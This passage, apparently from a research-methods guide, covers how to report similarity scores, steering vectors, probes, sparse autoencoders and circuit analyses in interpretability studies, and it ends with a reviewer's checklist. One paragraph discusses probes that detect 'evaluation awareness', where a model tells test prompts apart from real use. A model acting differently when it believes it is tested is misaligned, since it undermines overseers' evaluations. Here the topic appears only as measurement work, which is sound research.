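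Each row describes a pair of models because a problem with either one can lower the score. SmolLM2's two versions are compared at layers two apart and still score 0.922, so a small difference in depth does not necessarily matter. Gemma's two versions are compared at layers six apart.

The "not reported" entries should stay in the table because they show readers what the score has not been checked against. Columns for the number of principal components and a permutation p-value would have the same entry in every row.

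The headline number needs only the measure, the number of items and any warning, for example "a rank correlation of 0.975 over 210 pairs of emotions". Figures that differ between models belong in the table, with a line beneath it for settings that all the models share, such as the texts and the token position.

The released files should include the exact model identifiers, texts, software versions, vectors at every layer and shuffled scores. Jeong released much of this, including the anisotropy at every layer. The most useful addition would be a vector for each passage before averaging, because readers could then estimate reliability themselves. With ten passages per emotion, the vectors from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would contain 210 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.7 megabytes in fp16.

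A flagged model also needs a one-sentence caveat wherever its score appears. For Gemma, it could read, "The score of 0.19 is unresolved, because the two versions come from different depths, the base model is unstable in fp16, and the reliability of both emotion tables is unknown." Nobody has tested whether the anisotropy of 0.997 explains the score, so a caveat that cited only anisotropy would be unsupported.

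### Steering vectors

Researchers often compute a steering vector as the difference between two average activations, for instance for happy and sad sentences:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The mean random cosine is irrelevant when a study uses cosine to compare vectors that are each the difference between two average activations. An offset shared by the activations adds the same amount to both averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

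Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They asked whether, in models that generate both text and images, a steering vector found in one medium also works in the other. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, random text activations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.75. They therefore centred the activations before comparing, for example, the average activation for happy images with the average for happy sentences. They noted that centring leaves the steering vectors unchanged.

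Their reliability figures are more useful for interpreting the steering vectors. Vectors from two random halves of the examples had a cosine of at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and left–right position in the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, where it was 0.45 to 0.84. The text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine of 0.47 in UniAR but only 0.02 in Liquid, and random noise between examples cannot explain a value that low. Even a split-half cosine of 0.45 implies a reliability of 0.62 for the full image vector. With a reliability of 0.95 for the text vector, the attenuation formula would reduce a true cosine of 0.47 to about 0.36.

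Studies often compare their cosines with the cosines between random directions in d dimensions, which have a standard deviation of 1/√d. This baseline is too narrow if the vectors fill only some of the dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* examined the vectors that layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, and found that they were concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions. The study's cut-off of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the six calculated from the random-direction baseline.

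*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the random-direction baseline and treats any cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. If its vectors were spread over only 500 dimensions, 0.05 would be barely more than one standard deviation from zero. Its main positive result, cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three vectors in Gemma-3 12B, would still be far above chance.

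Those three vectors come from layers 12 to 41. The paper compares them directly because every layer adds to the same residual stream, but directions can drift with depth. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a cosine of only 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers, and the similarity faded over about ten layers. The relations between concepts were much more stable, with an RSA score of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers, although noise from using the same texts at every layer may have inflated that score. A low cosine between vectors from distant layers is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) avoids this problem by computing cosines within each layer and averaging them.

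For steering vectors, it also helps to report the average cosine between the vector and the individual activation differences that were averaged to make it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses this figure to measure how well a single direction summarises the examples. Its chance level is above zero because each difference is part of the average. For n perpendicular differences of equal length, it is 1/√n, or 0.25 for 16 examples.

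The typical length of an activation is also worth printing when a study compares steering strengths. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) re-examined an earlier experiment that had added a vector of length 5 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The median activation there had a length of 2.46, so the added vector was about twice as long. At a layer with activations of length 50, the same vector would be a tenth as long as the activation.

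### Probes

A linear probe computes w · h + b from an activation h, where w and b are fitted. Adding an offset m to every activation changes the result by the constant w · m, which b can cancel. Anisotropy figures are therefore mostly irrelevant to probes, apart from rounding error. Token position, layer choice and the information already in the input matter much more.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to predict properties such as a word's last letter in 16 models. They measured accuracy above a floor, which was the best result from simple predictors that use only features of the word such as its length. When the probe read the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.307 above the floor and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 0.344. When it read the last token of a question about the letter, the scores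 were 0.257 and 0.434. The gap between the two models was 0.04 at the first position and 0.18 at the second.

Acharya and colleagues probed twelve layers in every model, so deeper models did not offer more layers to choose from. They also chose the layer on separate data. Taking the highest accuracy instead would have raised the reported accuracy by at most 0.019 on any task.

An extraction problem can also affect just one model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on the last token to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The probes worked best in the middle to late layers of five models, but in Nemotron3-49B they were near chance after the first few layers. Researchers who probed only that token could mistake the near-chance results for a lack of evaluation awareness.

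*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as emotional tone and concreteness, using three extraction methods: each word alone, in a fixed question, or averaged over 50 sentences. The choice of method changed the results about as much as the choice of model.

Tikhomirova and Wulff's main score, selectivity, is the probe's R² minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, where negative values mean worse predictions than always guessing the average. A probe with an R² of 0.30 could have a selectivity of 0.31 or 0.88, depending only on how badly the shuffled probe did. In encoder models, 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 30% of the best layers by raw R². Other probing studies should print both scores, as Tikhomirova and Wulff do.

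Shuffling also cannot show whether a probe relies only on properties of the prompt. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would lead to an unusual kind of response, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. From layer 16 onward, it beat all 200 shuffled runs. But a similar probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which never gave such responses, reached 0.72. Much of the accuracy therefore came from properties of the prompts that a small model also represents.

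### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + b

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Because b can absorb a shared offset, the model's mean random cosine is rarely the most useful diagnostic.

Researchers can match features from two SAEs trained at the same point in one model by the cosine between their directions. Directions from different models lie in different spaces, so researchers instead check which features are active on the same text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two approaches can disagree completely. For example, two features might add the same direction, one only in English texts and the other only in French. Their cosine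 is 1, but they are never active together. A paper should therefore state which similarity measure it used.

An offset can still cause trouble in the feature strengths. Suvorikova and colleagues measure joint activity as

E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where E is an average over inputs. Suppose two features are always active, with independent strengths that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. They score 1/1.25, or 0.80, despite being unrelated. Two features that are independently active on 1% of tokens score at most 0.01. The share of tokens on which each feature is active is thus a better diagnostic here than the anisotropy of the model.

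Matching studies also need a cut-off for calling two features the same. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports match rates at five cosine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. The matching rule may matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), taking each feature's nearest match gave almost the same set of matched features as forcing one-to-one matches, with an overlap of 0.978. But two matchings can pair the same features even when few of the pairs are strongly aligned, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

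Studies that report a match rate between models should also report the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model from different random initializations. These SAEs learn partly different features, so 100% is an unrealistic ceiling.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training one dictionary for four models. Studies of shared dictionaries should print results with active features selected jointly across models and separately for each model, because joint selection can produce agreement by construction. An earlier method, SPARC, gave higher correlations between models than SharedSAE under joint selection, but lower ones under separate selection. For Gemma-3, SPARC's features explained 63% of the variance under joint selection and only 25% under separate selection.

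*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares the 32 most active features in each of two models at the same place in a text, and reports an overlap of about 0.60 beside a chance level of about 0.001. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets, so 0.60 means that about 24 of the 32 are shared. Shuffling the text positions would be a stricter test, because it would also account for features that are active almost everywhere.

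### Languages within one model

When a study uses cosine to compare languages inside one model, the offset and the length of the texts both matter. Diera and colleagues report both. Their Python programs averaged about 280 characters and their Rust programs about 1,700. Keeping only programs of 200 to 800 characters reduced the sixfold difference in average length to a factor of 1.6 and left at least 146 programs per language. A table for such a study should give the number and average length of the texts in each language. It does not need to match depths across models or show that two software libraries agree.

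Centring can raise an overall score while lowering the score for the comparison that matters. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. The groups' activations were highly anisotropic, with a mean-norm ratio of 0.95. At layer 17, centring raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301. But the study was about differences within one type of group, such as combinations of age and political party, and centring lowered the correlation there. Studies should therefore report scores with and without centring for the comparison that supports their conclusion.

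Studies that report SAE features shared across languages should also print the share for unrelated problems as a baseline. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that 87 to 96% of features were shared in Gemma, but only 4 to 6% in Llama, when the models read the same problems in different languages. The baseline would show whether Gemma's figure is high because its features are active on nearly every problem, in which case unrelated problems would share almost as many.

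### Circuits

In a circuit study, researchers look for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, often by activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, copy one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how far the output recovers. They don't compare angles in this method, so they don't need to report anisotropy.

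Lan and colleagues list other choices that can change the result, including the corrupted prompt and the output metric. A small example shows how the metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference is the log of the odds it gives the correct one. Each component affects only one of two prompts:

| Component | Logit difference on that prompt | Average gain in logit difference | Average gain in probability |
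|---|---|---|---|
| A | From −8 to −4 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| B | From −1 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.23 |

A patching study should report both logit difference and probability, because one component can look more important by the first metric and another by the second. It should also report results for several kinds of corrupted prompt and check that removing any component from the proposed circuit makes it perform worse.

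Geometric diagnostics are relevant if a circuit study uses cosines to find its connections. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) warns that a high cosine between two SAE features does not show that one affects the other. Two earlier features can also activate a later one together, even if each has a low cosine with it. An intervention is a better test of such a connection than any correction for anisotropy.

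### Closed models

For a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Jeong, Sofroniew and colleagues' catalogue for that model contains 171 emotion directions.

A developer could make most checks possible without releasing the model. A table of cosines between 171 emotion vectors has 14,535 entries. If the developer published two such tables, each computed from half of the texts, outsiders could estimate reliability from how closely the tables agree. They could also compare either table with one from an open model and shuffle the labels to test whether the match exceeds chance. The developer would still have to supply the mean random cosine, component count, relative depth and numerical precision.

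If these figures are missing, a paper that uses the closed model's results should mark the figures "not available" and treat a low similarity as inconclusive.

### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can take these questions in order:

1. Does the result depend on angles or distances between activations? If it depends only on changes in the model's output, as in most patching studies, the reviewer should not ask for anisotropy figures.
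2. Could another team extract the same activations? If the paper omits the model version, chat template, token position or exact layer, a difference between models may come from the extraction, and the reviewer should ask for these details before judging the claim.
3. How high is the score when the items no longer correspond? If shuffled items often score as high as the real ones, with any search over layers repeated, the study has no evidence of similarity.
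4. Does the conclusion change after centring or after removing the largest components? If it does, the authors need independent evidence for the version they prefer.
5. If the score is low, do repeated measurements on fresh texts agree? If they do not, the authors cannot conclude that the models differ.
6. Does the result hold at neighbouring layers and with the flagged models included? If it does not, the abstract should limit the claim to the layers and models for which it holds.
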